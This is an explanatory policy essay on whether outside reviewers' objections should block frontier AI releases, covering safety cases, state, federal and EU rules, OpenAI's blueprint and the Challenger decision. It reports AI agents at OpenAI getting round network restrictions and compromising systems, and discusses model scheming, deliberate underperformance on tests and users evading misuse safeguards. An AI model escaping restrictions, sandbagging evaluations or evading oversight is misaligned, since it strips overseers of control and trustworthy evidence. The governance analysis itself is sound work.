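# Whether an unresolved reviewer objection should block frontier AI deployment by default

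## What a reviewer's objection is and what a default rule decides

Frontier AI models are general-purpose systems at least as capable as the most advanced ones already in use. Before a company releases one, reviewers from outside the team that built it may examine the company's evidence that the model is safe enough to release. If a reviewer finds a gap in that evidence that the company disputes or cannot close before the planned release date, someone needs a rule for deciding whether to release the model.

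Under an advisory default, the company may release the model unless someone with authority stops it. Under a blocking default, a qualifying objection bars release until the reviewer withdraws it, accepts an answer to it, or loses a ruling on it. A temporary hold is an intermediate option that blocks release for a set period and lapses unless a regulator or court confirms it.

In current practice, a reviewer's objection is mostly advisory. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) separates the ability to build a system, the ability to check it and the authority to stop it. It argues that in most AI laboratories an outsider "can ask, warn or publish, but cannot stop anything".

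### Safety cases and the people who review them

Reviewers increasingly examine safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal practice to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Aerospace, carmaking and healthcare adopted it later, and AI developers began to adopt it around 2024.

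*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts. The objective defines "safe enough", for instance a yearly chance below one in ten million that the system causes an event killing 1,000 or more people. The argument splits that objective into smaller claims that together imply it. Evidence, such as test results, supports the smaller claims, and the scope states the conditions under which the safety case holds. The starting assumption is that the system is unsafe, and the developer has to argue that it is safe enough.

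The developer writes the case, a reviewer checks it, and a decision-maker such as a board or a regulator decides whether to deploy. Sometimes a regulator both checks the case and decides. The default rule applies when these roles are separate and the reviewer concludes that the case fails, but the decision-maker still wants to go ahead.

At OpenAI and Anthropic, the company's own leadership decides. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the result. The group can recommend approving deployment, doing more evaluation, or strengthening protections, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. In May, OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

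Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, staff experts draft a Risk Report covering the company's models. Colleagues and usually some outsiders comment on it, and then the chief executive and an officer responsible for the policy make the final decision. The board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust learn of the decision afterwards, unless the argument for it relies heavily on the risk that other companies' models pose anyway, in which case both must approve it. Anthropic also intends outside reviewers to publish comments on the reports, and since April the trust has been able to request such a review and approve the choice of reviewer, according to Anthropic's change log (2026). But Risk Reports appear every three to six months rather than with each new model, so an outsider's criticism may well arrive weeks after a model goes on sale.

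Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, found that outside assessment as of December 2025 was voluntary, concentrated at a few developers and dependent on those developers' goodwill. Most assessors could only query a model as an ordinary customer would. A few had privileged or early access, and two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested some models before release. Access has probably improved since then. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that in September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI committed their companies to giving outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access. Such access lets reviewers see more but gives them no power over the release date.

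### How an objection arises and why it can stay open

Safety engineers call a reason for doubting a claim in a safety case a "defeater". *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) provides a good example. Google DeepMind had argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming (covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend). DeepMind reasoned that a model would need both a basic awareness of its own situation and the stealth of a top human operator to cause such harm, and tests suggested that Gemini lacked the necessary abilities. The argument relied partly on an analogy with human employees. Ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled employees from doing severe harm, so DeepMind inferred that a model under similar oversight would have to be exceptionally stealthy.

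The reviewers looked for counterexamples and found two. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows machines. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed bad code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. Access to a privileged system on a day when ordinary controls failed was enough to cause both incidents, without any stealth.

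A developer can answer such an objection by disputing its relevance (both cases were accidents, not sabotage), supplying new evidence, or narrowing the claim until the objection no longer applies. It can also concede that some doubt remains. Barrett and colleagues allow such "residual doubt" in a safety-critical case only where someone has assessed the risk, communicated it and accepted it. Google had itself listed several defeaters but had not quantified them or explained why the remaining risk was acceptable.

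Many objections should be resolved quickly. Brundage and colleagues want companies to have a structured way to correct an auditor's factual errors without being able to influence its conclusions. Harder objections take longer. The Gemini review occupied six people for about a day a week over three months, roughly four person-months, and produced one round of criticism. Google clarified its main claim beforehand and could comment on a draft near the end, but there was no sustained exchange. An objection can therefore remain unresolved past a release date even when both sides act in good faith.

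The timing of AI safety cases makes this more likely. Feakins and colleagues point out that engineers in older industries begin the safety case during design and maintain it until they retire the system, whereas AI safety cases mostly justify a finished model at deployment. A reviewer who first sees the argument at that stage will raise objections late, when they take the most work to answer.

### An invented example

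Suppose a developer plans to release a new model publicly through a chat product and an API. The model could give a novice expert help with a biological weapon. The safety case therefore rests on misuse safeguards, which UK AISI's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* defines as technical measures to prevent users from eliciting harmful information or actions. Here they include training the model to refuse, filtering inputs and outputs, and banning suspicious accounts. Five outside reviewers examine the safety case. Ten days before release, one objects that the safeguard tests used only English prompts.

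*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) gives a worked safety case of the same type. Experts write a set of harmful requests. A red team, people paid to get round the safeguards, then tries to make the model fulfil them, and the developer records how long this takes. The English-only objection is to one of the supporting claims, that the set of requests is representative of what real users would ask.

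The problem then affects the developer's estimate of expected harm. In the risk model that Clymer and colleagues use, a novice who makes Q requests a day would complete r requests in r/Q days without safeguards. With safeguards, the same progress takes r/Q + E(r) days, where E(r) is the time spent evading them. As an invented example, 60 requests at three a day take 20 days. If the English tests put evasion time at 120 days, the total is 140 days. If the filters are weak in another language and evasion there takes five days, the total is 25. The developer estimates expected harm by multiplying the number of attempts by the damage from a success and by the average chance of success, given how long people are willing to persist. Far more people will persist for 25 days than for 140, so the estimate rises, perhaps past the limit the developer has set.

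Nobody knows whether such a language exists. The reviewer has shown that a number in the safety case lacks support, but not that the model is dangerous. Clymer and colleagues have their hypothetical developer promise not to deploy any model whose estimated risk exceeds the limit. That promise doesn't block deployment here because the estimate, which the reviewer disputes, is under the limit.

Eight days before release, the developer replies that the filters run on a multilingual model and that the red team could have written in any language. The reviewer answers that nobody on the team used that option. Six days before, the developer hires native speakers of six languages to repeat the tests, which will take three weeks. Three days before, it runs a machine-translated copy of the request set, and the safeguards hold. The reviewer agrees that this helps but considers a translated list, tried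 once, a much weaker test than a fluent speaker who keeps trying. The other four reviewers have no objections. Whether the release goes ahead on schedule now depends on the default rule.

| Day | Advisory default | Blocking default |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day before | The chief executive reads the objection and the partial answer, and keeps the launch date. | The objection is still open, so the developer calls off the launch. |
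| Release day | The model goes public. The reviewer is free to complain. | The model stays unreleased. |
| 15 days after | The new tests finish. The public has had the model for 15 days. | The new tests finish. Customers have waited 15 days. |
| 16 days after, if the tests found a weak language | The developer repairs the filters or restricts access. Anyone who found the weakness first has had two weeks' use of it. | The developer repairs the filters before the public can reach the model. |
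| 16 days after, if they found none | Nothing changes, and a delay would have gained nothing. | The reviewer withdraws the objection and the model goes out 16 days late. |

The objection and the evidence are the same in both columns. On release day no one has established whether the reviewer is right, and neither default requires anyone to. The developer can release the model despite this uncertainty under the advisory default, but not under the blocking default.

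### Four choices that people run together

Blocking a deployment involves at least four decisions that an institution can settle separately, though people often argue about it as if it were a single decision.

The first choice is who must act for a release to stop, which is what the words "advisory" and "blocking" describe. Buhl and colleagues set out both versions for governments. A regulator could require developers to submit safety cases but have no power to restrict deployment, so a release could go ahead without its response. Or it could work as regulators of nuclear power, petrochemical installations and railways do, and withhold a licence until it approves the case. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe an even stricter rule for rocket launches, in which the launch team polls every station and a single "no-go" holds the rocket, even if that station doesn't persuade the others.

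Safety cases put the burden of proof on the developer, and some proposals would write that into law as "affirmative safety", a requirement that developers show risks are below a set level. But putting the burden on the developer doesn't determine whom it must persuade. In the invented example, the developer has persuaded its chief executive and four of the five reviewers, and whether it has met its burden depends on whose opinion counts. So a developer can meet the burden in full and still release the model over a reviewer's objection.

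A third matter is what happens while the objection is unresolved. An advisory default could require close monitoring of the model until the new tests finish, and a blocking default could still give a few vetted customers access. Clymer and colleagues give their hypothetical developer one month to correct a deployment once the estimated risk starts to climb. In one of their simulations, risk took three months to cross the limit after a method of defeating all the safeguards appeared, so one month was enough. They call the one-month figure arbitrary and say it would be far too slow if a user could cause large-scale harm within days.

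The last question is who can override an objection. OpenAI's leadership can reject its Safety Advisory Group's recommendations, so the group's objection does not bind leadership. If the chief executive in the invented example had the same power, the model could still ship on the planned day under a blocking default, provided the chief executive signed. If a regulator had that power instead, the developer would have to convince someone with no stake in the launch. Rosenbacke and colleagues would require a record, made before the decision takes effect, of who challenged it and whether the decision-maker accepted, overrode or ignored the challenge. The record would name anyone who overrode a warning. It would not stop a release, but it would make an override harder to disown later.

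### What counts as deployment

A rule that blocks "deployment" must also define which kinds of deployment it covers. In the invented example, the developer plans to give the public access to a model that stays on the developer's servers. The developer could instead give access to selected customers, use the model only inside the company, or publish the weights, which are the numerical parameters that make up the trained model.

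The objection is much weaker when the release is limited to selected customers. If the developer admits only twenty hospitals whose staff are identifiable and all work in English, the existing tests cover most of what those users will type. The reviewer might reasonably approve that release and still object to the public one.

Internal use is harder to define than public release and usually comes before it. Barrett and colleagues could not tell whether "internal deployment" in Google DeepMind's safety case meant some of the laboratory's own teams or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and products such as Search and Android. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) note that companies often deploy their most advanced systems internally before anyone else has them, and that outsiders know far less about how companies make those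 decisions than about public releases. By the time the reviewer in the example objects, the developer's staff may have relied on the model for months, and a rule that covers only public release would not affect that use.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download the model, run it and retrain it, as RUSI's *Secure Third Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026) explains. Filters and account bans work because the developer controls the servers. Someone running a private copy can leave them out, and the developer cannot recall the copy. Clymer and colleagues leave open-weight models out of their safety case for misuse safeguards. Testing the safeguards in six more languages would not save the developer's case for an open-weight release, because users could run the model without those safeguards.

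## The case for treating objections as advice

In the United States and the European Union, a developer can lawfully release a frontier model while an outside reviewer still objects. Some rules require the developer to publish its safety plans or bring in outside evaluators, and some let an authority intervene, but none requires the reviewer's agreement before release. Supporters of treating objections as advice want to keep it that way even if testing becomes mandatory. OpenAI published a detailed proposal of this kind in June 2026.

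### State laws

California's SB 53 applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Its stricter duties apply to "large" developers, which also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Kodama and Chen (2026) explain in *Frontier AI safety regulations* that a large developer must publish and follow a framework describing how it assesses catastrophic risk, works with third parties and secures its model weights. Each breach of the framework can cost the developer up to $1 million.

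Under SB 53, the reviewer who objected to the English-only tests in the invented example could complain to the state that the developer had broken its own framework. The complaint might succeed if the framework promised tests in several languages, but probably not if it promised only "appropriate" testing. A company could promise to hold any release that an outside reviewer opposed, and California could then fine it for breaking that promise, but the law doesn't require companies to make one. The fine is also small, since $1 million is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for a company just over the revenue threshold.

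Employees have better options for reporting danger than outsiders do. A large developer must let staff who work on risk report serious dangers anonymously inside the company, and must update them monthly on its response. They can also report to the state's Attorney General or to federal authorities, and the company must not retaliate. A reviewer who works for another organisation may not have the same protection.

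New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Kodama and Chen consider it very similar to California's SB 53, although it demands more detailed frameworks and gives developers 72 hours rather than 15 days to report an incident. Illinois has enacted SB 315. According to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), all three states built their laws around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. None of these tools lets a reviewer hold up a release.

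The institute considers mandatory transparency the right place to start, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, gives a similar rationale for SB 53. Lawmakers may entrench rules that don't work if they act too early, or leave people exposed to serious risks if they wait. California therefore lets companies, which have much of the expertise, design their own safeguards and disclose evidence about them, while government bodies check their claims. The report describes this as a first step that should produce evidence for later laws. It also predicts that many governments will want confidence in a model's safety testing before allowing its deployment.

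### Federal testing and the White House accord

Federal review is voluntary. In May 2026 CAISI signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described this as a sharp change for an administration that had prioritised speed. Developers may give the testers versions of a model without some or all of its safeguards, and evaluators from across the government may provide feedback, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). A CAISI evaluator who noticed the English-only tests could therefore tell the developer about them, but the developer could still launch the model.

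In June, President Trump ordered officials to create a broader framework for reviewing frontier models, based on voluntary early access rather than a mandatory licence. Fortune (2026) reported that officials presented the framework to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies in August, and that the companies agreed to it. The blogger Goryachev (2026), in *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary*, writes that a company can submit a model up to 30 days before public release. But the administration kept the document private, including the thresholds that decide which models it covers, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that it was still unpublished. The public therefore can't tell whether an evaluator's objection entitles anyone even to a written answer.

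On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord on AI safety. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the accord calls for each company to monitor its models during training and deployment, and for an internal team to check that the monitoring works. An outside auditor should then make its own assessment. An independent board committee should receive reports from all of them and see that the company fixes any problems.

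An auditor who disagrees with the chief executive could therefore take the matter to the board committee. But the accord gives the auditor no say over release dates and creates no new regulatory requirements. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and expected the companies to police each other. PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign Safety Pact With No Teeth* (2026) notes that it carries no penalties.

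Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the signatories agreed in December to hire their outside auditors by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls by 31 January. They also aim for the independent board committee to meet by the end of January. The commitments are still voluntary, and there is no deadline for the auditors to finish, so a company could meet every date and release several models before its auditor had reported on anything.

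The permanent, employee-level access that Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators in September could matter more in practice than the accord. An evaluator working alongside the safeguards team might have noticed the English-only prompts when the team chose them, months before the launch instead of ten days before, while the developer still had time to hire native speakers. With embedded evaluators, fewer objections should remain open on release day, but the companies would still decide what to do about those that do.

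### The European Union and the companies' own rules

European rules give outside evaluators a firmer role. Under the EU's Code of Practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed, developers should have qualified independent evaluators test each new frontier model unless it meets the code's definition of "similarly safe or safer". Kodama and Chen note that the code recommends giving evaluators at least 20 business days of access before release and adequate documentation, computing power and staff. Meta chose not to sign and must show another way that it complies with the EU's AI Act.

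In the invented example, the native-speaker tests take three weeks. Twenty business days would have been enough to get the results before the launch if an evaluator raised the problem in the first few days, but not if the evaluator noticed it in the last week.

The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026, and the AI Act lets it restrict a model's availability or have the model withdrawn. A reviewer who persuades the Commission can therefore get a model off the market. But the objection alone does not suspend deployment. The Commission has to take up the matter, and if officials are unconvinced or busy, the model stays available.

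Company frameworks, including OpenAI's and Anthropic's, also leave the final decision to the company's leadership. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its published framework under SB 53, provides that OpenAI "may" seek outside experts' opinions to help its Safety Advisory Group judge a proposed deployment. Because this consultation is optional, the provision gives California little to enforce.

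In the same document, OpenAI makes a firmer commitment not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless it adds enough protection to bring the risk down. It also reports having treated some models as past a danger threshold when it could not rule that out, even without direct evidence. So OpenAI sometimes acts cautiously when it has doubts, but an outside expert with the same doubts can't make it do so.

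### OpenAI's blueprint

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) would make government evaluation compulsory but keep its conclusions advisory. Congress would first establish CAISI as a permanent body with its own funding, faster hiring and access to classified computing. Once CAISI had enough expertise and capacity, developers of the most capable models would have to submit them for evaluation before public release. CAISI would examine what a model can do, how well its safeguards work and how risky the system would be once deployed. Clear thresholds would determine when a later version needed a new evaluation.

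CAISI would recommend improvements but could not approve or block a release. The developer would decide whether to release the model and would have to publish CAISI's findings and its own response to them. Congress would set a deadline for the evaluation. If CAISI missed the deadline for any reason, including a lack of staff or hardware, the developer could release the model "without penalty".

If CAISI's evaluators raised the English-only objection under this law, they might recommend tests by native speakers. The developer could publish that recommendation, add the results from its machine-translated prompts, explain why it thought these were good enough, and launch on schedule.

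Other parts of the blueprint would put some pressure on the developer. Each large developer would hire an independent auditor every year to check its compliance with the safety rules. Federal agencies could use a frontier system only if it had undergone a recognised safety evaluation, so a developer with government customers would have a reason to wait for CAISI even after a missed deadline. But a model with a damning evaluation would still qualify, because the rule requires only that an evaluation has taken place. In return for these obligations, federal law would override state laws on the same frontier risks.

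OpenAI also writes that democratic governments, not private companies acting alone, must ultimately determine the rules and safeguards. Developers could still decide each release under this principle if governments set general rules and companies apply them. The principle is less compatible with letting the developer decide when the disagreement is about whether a company has applied a rule correctly.

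### Why leave the decision with the developer

If any one reviewer can block a release, each additional reviewer makes a mistaken block more likely. Suppose each of five reviewers has a 10 percent chance of wrongly objecting to a model that is safe enough, and their errors are independent. The chance that at least one of them objects is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 percent. Real reviewers read the same documents and probably share some of their errors, which would lower the figure, but it would stay above the 10 percent for a single reviewer.

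The reviewer also loses little by raising a false alarm. The developer loses sales and its customers wait, while the reviewer is likely to get more blame for missing a danger than for worrying about one that wasn't there. An advisory default leaves the decision to the chief executive, who can weigh one objection against four favourable opinions and the cost of delay. But the chief executive has a bias too, because the company collects the revenue from an early launch, while people outside it would suffer much of the harm from a bad one.

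A veto might also leave reviewers knowing less. Developers can currently choose to show CAISI a model without its safeguards, and they would have less reason to do so if the results could cancel a launch. A reader commenting on Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, a blog post about the proposal, worried that laboratories would train models to underperform on any test that could block a launch. A law could compel access to a model, but it would be harder to ensure that testing revealed the model's full capabilities.

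It is also unclear whether a government agency could do the job. OpenAI wants CAISI to build expertise, capacity and credibility before it takes on major new duties. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique for the Institute for Security and Technology that reuses OpenAI's title, Khan (2026) explains why this could take years. A draft House bill implies a budget of about $100 million a year. Testing a finished model is fairly cheap, but CAISI would have to compete with AI companies for scarce experts and set up computing systems for classified work.

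Researchers also have no agreed way to measure some of the dangers that OpenAI wants CAISI to assess. Khan's examples include loss of control over a model and recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up AI development. An agency with a veto would sometimes refuse permission based on tests that experts still dispute. That is a good reason not to give CAISI broad blocking powers now, but a weaker reason to deny them permanently, especially since, as Khan notes, there are only about five frontier developers to assess.

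OpenAI also objects to having "a single institutional gatekeeper". It would let companies share models with independent researchers and other evaluators before or alongside CAISI's review, so that more than one body's opinion would be available. Khan, who criticises much of the blueprint, accepts that not placing a single government censor between a company and its release has real value.

Political interference is a realistic concern. CAISI, which the administration now calls the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is formally an independent division of the Commerce Department. In November, PBS News carried an Associated Press report, *AP sources* (2026), that CAISI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. That doesn't prove that anyone has interfered with an evaluation, but if the agency could block releases, a president could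 use it to punish one company or favour another.

Removing the veto limits that kind of abuse more than it limits capture by industry. Khan expects CAISI to hire from the labs, because few people elsewhere have the necessary experience, and to develop its tests with the companies it evaluates. Companies could then influence what counts as dangerous. A captured CAISI without a veto couldn't delay a rival's model, but it could still reassure the public about a model that deserved a warning.

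### When the evaluator runs out of time

Khan's main criticism concerns what happens when CAISI misses its evaluation deadline. The evaluation would be compulsory on paper, but it would constrain developers only as far as CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up with them. More models would be released without a finished evaluation when CAISI was busiest. Khan points out that this reverses the usual logic of precaution, because the regulator's lack of time becomes a reason to release the model.

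The best argument for a deadline is that making every model wait for a completed evaluation could create a growing backlog, even if CAISI's evaluators are excellent. Suppose CAISI can complete four evaluations a quarter and developers submit six models. Under OpenAI's rule, two models a quarter would reach the public without a completed evaluation. If every model had to wait for CAISI to finish, the queue would grow by two each quarter, and after a year eight models would be waiting even though nobody had found anything wrong with them.

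Khan suggests either matching CAISI's funding to the number of evaluations or replacing automatic permission with a time-limited extension. An extension would help with a temporary backlog, such as when two companies launch in the same month, but would do little about a permanent shortage of capacity, because the extended deadlines would also pass. With six models arriving for evaluation each quarter and only four finishing, CAISI needs 50% more capacity whatever the deadline rule.

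The deadline could also give a company that expected a bad evaluation a reason to answer CAISI's questions slowly, since it could release the model once time ran out. The blueprint doesn't address this. Congress could fix it fairly easily by pausing the deadline whenever CAISI was waiting for the developer, and a company acting in good faith would lose nothing.

CAISI could not stop a release even with unlimited staff. Khan compares the proposed evaluator to a well-funded government red team with a disclosure requirement. The strength of the advisory default therefore depends on what happens after CAISI publishes a warning.

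### Publicity, liability and informal pressure

A published warning could embarrass a company, worry its customers and prompt questions from journalists and legislators. Under the blueprint, the developer would at least have to answer CAISI in public, which is more than the White House's unpublished framework is known to require.

Publicity works less well for some of the most serious objections. If CAISI announced that a model's safeguards against biological misuse were untested outside English, it would tell attackers where to try first. The developer would have a legitimate reason to withhold that detail, but without it the public could hardly judge the developer's response. OpenAI would let companies redact their transparency reports for security and to protect trade secrets. Khan argues that companies could hide almost anything on those grounds. He recommends that they file a complete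 version with a regulator and that someone rule on disputed redactions.

Liability gives the developer a reason to take a warning seriously even if the public never sees it. It also supports the argument that whoever decides to deploy a model should be responsible for that decision. If CAISI approved models, a company sued after a disaster could say it had relied on the government's approval. Under the blueprint, the company would have to defend its own decision, perhaps against a written warning it had chosen not to follow.

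How much this would deter a company depends on details that OpenAI's blueprint leaves out. The blueprint would preserve accountability for severe harms and rule out blanket protection from lawsuits, but Khan notes that it doesn't specify what standard of care a developer must meet, who could sue, or whether following the framework would shield a company or only count as evidence that it had been careful.

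Mowshowitz, who broadly welcomes the blueprint, has similar doubts about penalties. He thinks fines of a million dollars would be far too small, and that even a billion might not be enough unless the government could also force a company to comply. He also worries that federal officials might ignore violations or pursue only some companies.

Khan thinks disclosure and liability can work together for most of the framework. A company that releases a flawed product can usually fix it and compensate the people it harmed, though it may lose some business. Khan considers the combination the weakest part of the design for the worst outcomes, because a lawsuit after a biological attack or a loss of control would not undo the damage, and the company might not have enough money to pay for it.

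Supporters answer that a serious warning would stop a release without a formal veto. Mowshowitz finds it hard to object to a time-limited evaluation that doesn't block deployment by itself, and thinks it would help the laboratories. He expects that if the results were alarming enough, the president and the national security agencies would act whether or not a law authorised them to, and the major companies would cooperate. He says the same of the June order, which he does not regard as entirely voluntary.

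This is plausible, but it is in tension with the fear of a political gatekeeper. If the White House can stop a launch by expressing its wishes, the government already has a kind of veto, without the published standard, deadline or right of appeal that a law could provide. In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, Dean Ball, a policy analyst who has since joined OpenAI, supported the blueprint because a civilian agency doing mostly unclassified tests would be unlikely to become a licensing authority. Ball thought the classified process under the June order could become one in practice.

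Informal pressure also works best when the danger is obvious. Officials would probably act if a test showed a model designing a new pathogen. They would be less likely to act if a developer had tested its safeguards only in English, even if people later bypassed them by using another language.

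## The case for blocking release until an objection is cleared

Supporters of a blocking default want the developer to answer an objection like the English-only one before launch, even if nobody has found a dangerous output.

Many arguments for blocking release start from affirmative safety. *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) proposes that regulators list the catastrophes that advanced AI might cause and set a maximum acceptable probability for each. A developer would then have to show that its work keeps the risk below that limit. The paper's illustrative limits are 1 in 100,000 for a global security threat from AI-enabled biological weapons and 1 in 1,000 for a severe economic shock. The approach comes from older industries. US nuclear reactor designers, for instance, must show that core damage is expected less than once in 10,000 years. The AI limits don't specify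 a time period, so it isn't clear whether 1 in 100,000 means per year or over a model's lifetime.

A developer could cite a model's behaviour, internal workings and training as evidence of safety, along with the company's security, safety culture and emergency plans. Wasil and colleagues consider behavioural tests more convincing when the inputs are numerous, varied and representative. The English prompts in the invented example are not very varied. Under affirmative safety, the reviewer wouldn't need to find a language in which the safeguards fail, because the developer would have to show that they hold. But the regulator would decide whether the developer had shown this, so the reviewer's doubt would block the release only if the regulator shared it.

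In 2026, some advocates proposed mandatory audits based on the same principle. The government would set a safety standard, an independent auditor would check each safety case against it before release, and a regulator could refuse any model that failed. The rules would initially cover about a dozen of the largest developers, who would also have to report incidents after release. These advocates admit that they don't know what level of risk should stop a release, or how to set a standard for abilities that nobody can measure reliably. They also note that auditors are few and depend on contracts with the laboratories.

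SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed, contained mandatory audits and prohibitions on deployment, according to Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026). The later SB 53 kept only transparency and incident reporting. Congress has since taken up both ideas. OpenAI has endorsed the FRONTIER Act, which would require outside safety reviews, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reports that Senate negotiators want the government to be able to block unsafe models. Neither required audits nor a power to block would make blocking the default, because, as in the EU, an objection alone would not stop a release.

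### Why an open question should hold up a release

Some releases are irreversible, most clearly when a developer publishes a model's weights. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that people control an irreversible decision only if they can prevent or constrain it before it takes effect. A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't take back what users have already learned from it. If the safeguards in the invented example are weak in some language, someone who obtains instructions for a weapon three days after launch will still have them when the developer repairs the filters on day 16.

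An advisory default relies on the developer to recognise trouble quickly, and Rosenbacke and colleagues describe a case in which OpenAI took two months to do so. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in the company's internal training and evaluations got round network restrictions and compromised parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI's engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. One incident can't establish a typical delay, but this one happened inside the company, where staff had full access, and misuse by customers could be harder to spot.

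This argument supports blocking release only where the possible harm is serious and hard to reverse. Even then, whether to wait depends on how likely the harm is and what would be lost by delaying.

Supporters also argue that the developer can usually produce the missing evidence more easily than anyone else. In the invented example, the developer has the model, the filters and the usage logs, and it can hire native speakers for three weeks. An outside reviewer would need money, permission and accounts that the developer's safeguards wouldn't ban.

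Under an advisory default, the developer has little incentive to run the tests. It will launch anyway, so a good result gains it little, while a bad result leaves a written record that it knew about a flaw. Under a blocking default, every day without a result costs it sales, so it would probably hire the native speakers on the day the objection arrives instead of four days later. A developer that expected the objection might include other languages in the original tests, which would make a block unnecessary.

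Aviation, pharmaceuticals and nuclear power lacked a mature safety science when regulators first demanded evidence of safety. Supporters of mandatory audits argue that this demand helped create one.

The incentive works only if someone knows how to produce the evidence. Showing that a model isn't hiding its motives is much harder than testing it in six more languages. In 2024, Wasil and colleagues knew of no way to guarantee that a powerful model reports its beliefs accurately. Methods have improved since, but a developer facing such an objection could still spend months on research without satisfying the reviewer. A block would then last until the science was settled. Some supporters would welcome that for a sufficiently dangerous model, but it is a much more demanding policy than a three-week delay for tests.

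The other main argument is about commercial pressure. A company can slow its own work but not its rivals', so Rosenbacke and colleagues expect companies to move faster than any of those companies thinks wise. They cite an estimate that Anthropic entered computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. Executives with commitments that large have a strong reason to find an objection unconvincing.

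Companies sometimes act on concerns they are free to ignore. OpenAI, for example, has treated some models as dangerous without direct evidence that they were. But companies probably fix what is easy to fix and are most tempted to override an objection when it threatens a launch date. A block that applied to every major developer would reduce that temptation, because a company that waited for its own tests would know that its rivals had to wait for theirs.

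### The Challenger launch

The launch of the space shuttle Challenger on 28 January 1986 is a well-documented example of an objection giving way to pressure. The Rogers Commission, the presidential commission that investigated the accident, reconstructed the decision to launch from the testimony of the people involved.

Circular seals called O-rings closed the joints in the shuttle's solid rocket boosters. On the afternoon before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster motors, learned that the morning would be extremely cold. The forecast for launch time was about 26°F (−3°C). The coldest seals on any previous flight had been at 53°F (12°C), and that flight had the worst leak of hot gas past a seal. In a teleconference that evening, Thiokol's vice-president of engineering, Robert Lund, recommended against launching with the seals below 53°F.

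Managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which oversaw the boosters, disputed the evidence. Gas had also leaked past a seal on a flight at 75°F. The Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly said, when asked, that he couldn't quantify his concern. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project for NASA, complained that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights, and that the rule might ground the shuttle until April. George Hardy, a senior Marshall official, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not recommend launching over Thiokol's objection.

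Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to confer privately and took about thirty. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson argued against the launch until they saw that nobody was listening. A senior vice-president then told Lund to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat". Four managers made the final decision without polling the engineers, and Thiokol rejoined the call and recommended launching.

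Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, kept arguing for a delay. He was told that this was not his concern and that his points would be passed on "in advisory capacity". Around midnight, two Marshall managers spoke to the head of the shuttle programme about the weather facing the booster recovery ships, but apparently did not mention the seals. The next morning a booster joint failed soon after lift-off, and all seven crew members died.

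Lund told the commission that NASA normally made Thiokol prove it was ready to fly. That evening he felt he had to prove it wasn't ready, and he couldn't: "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work." Under an advisory default, the reviewer in the invented example has the same problem until someone has run the tests.

But Hardy's remark suggests that Thiokol had something close to a veto over the Challenger launch, as long as it kept objecting. Thiokol withdrew its objection under pressure, and the commission concluded that its managers did so to accommodate a major customer. A formal blocking rule might therefore have changed nothing if Thiokol's managers could still have lifted the block.

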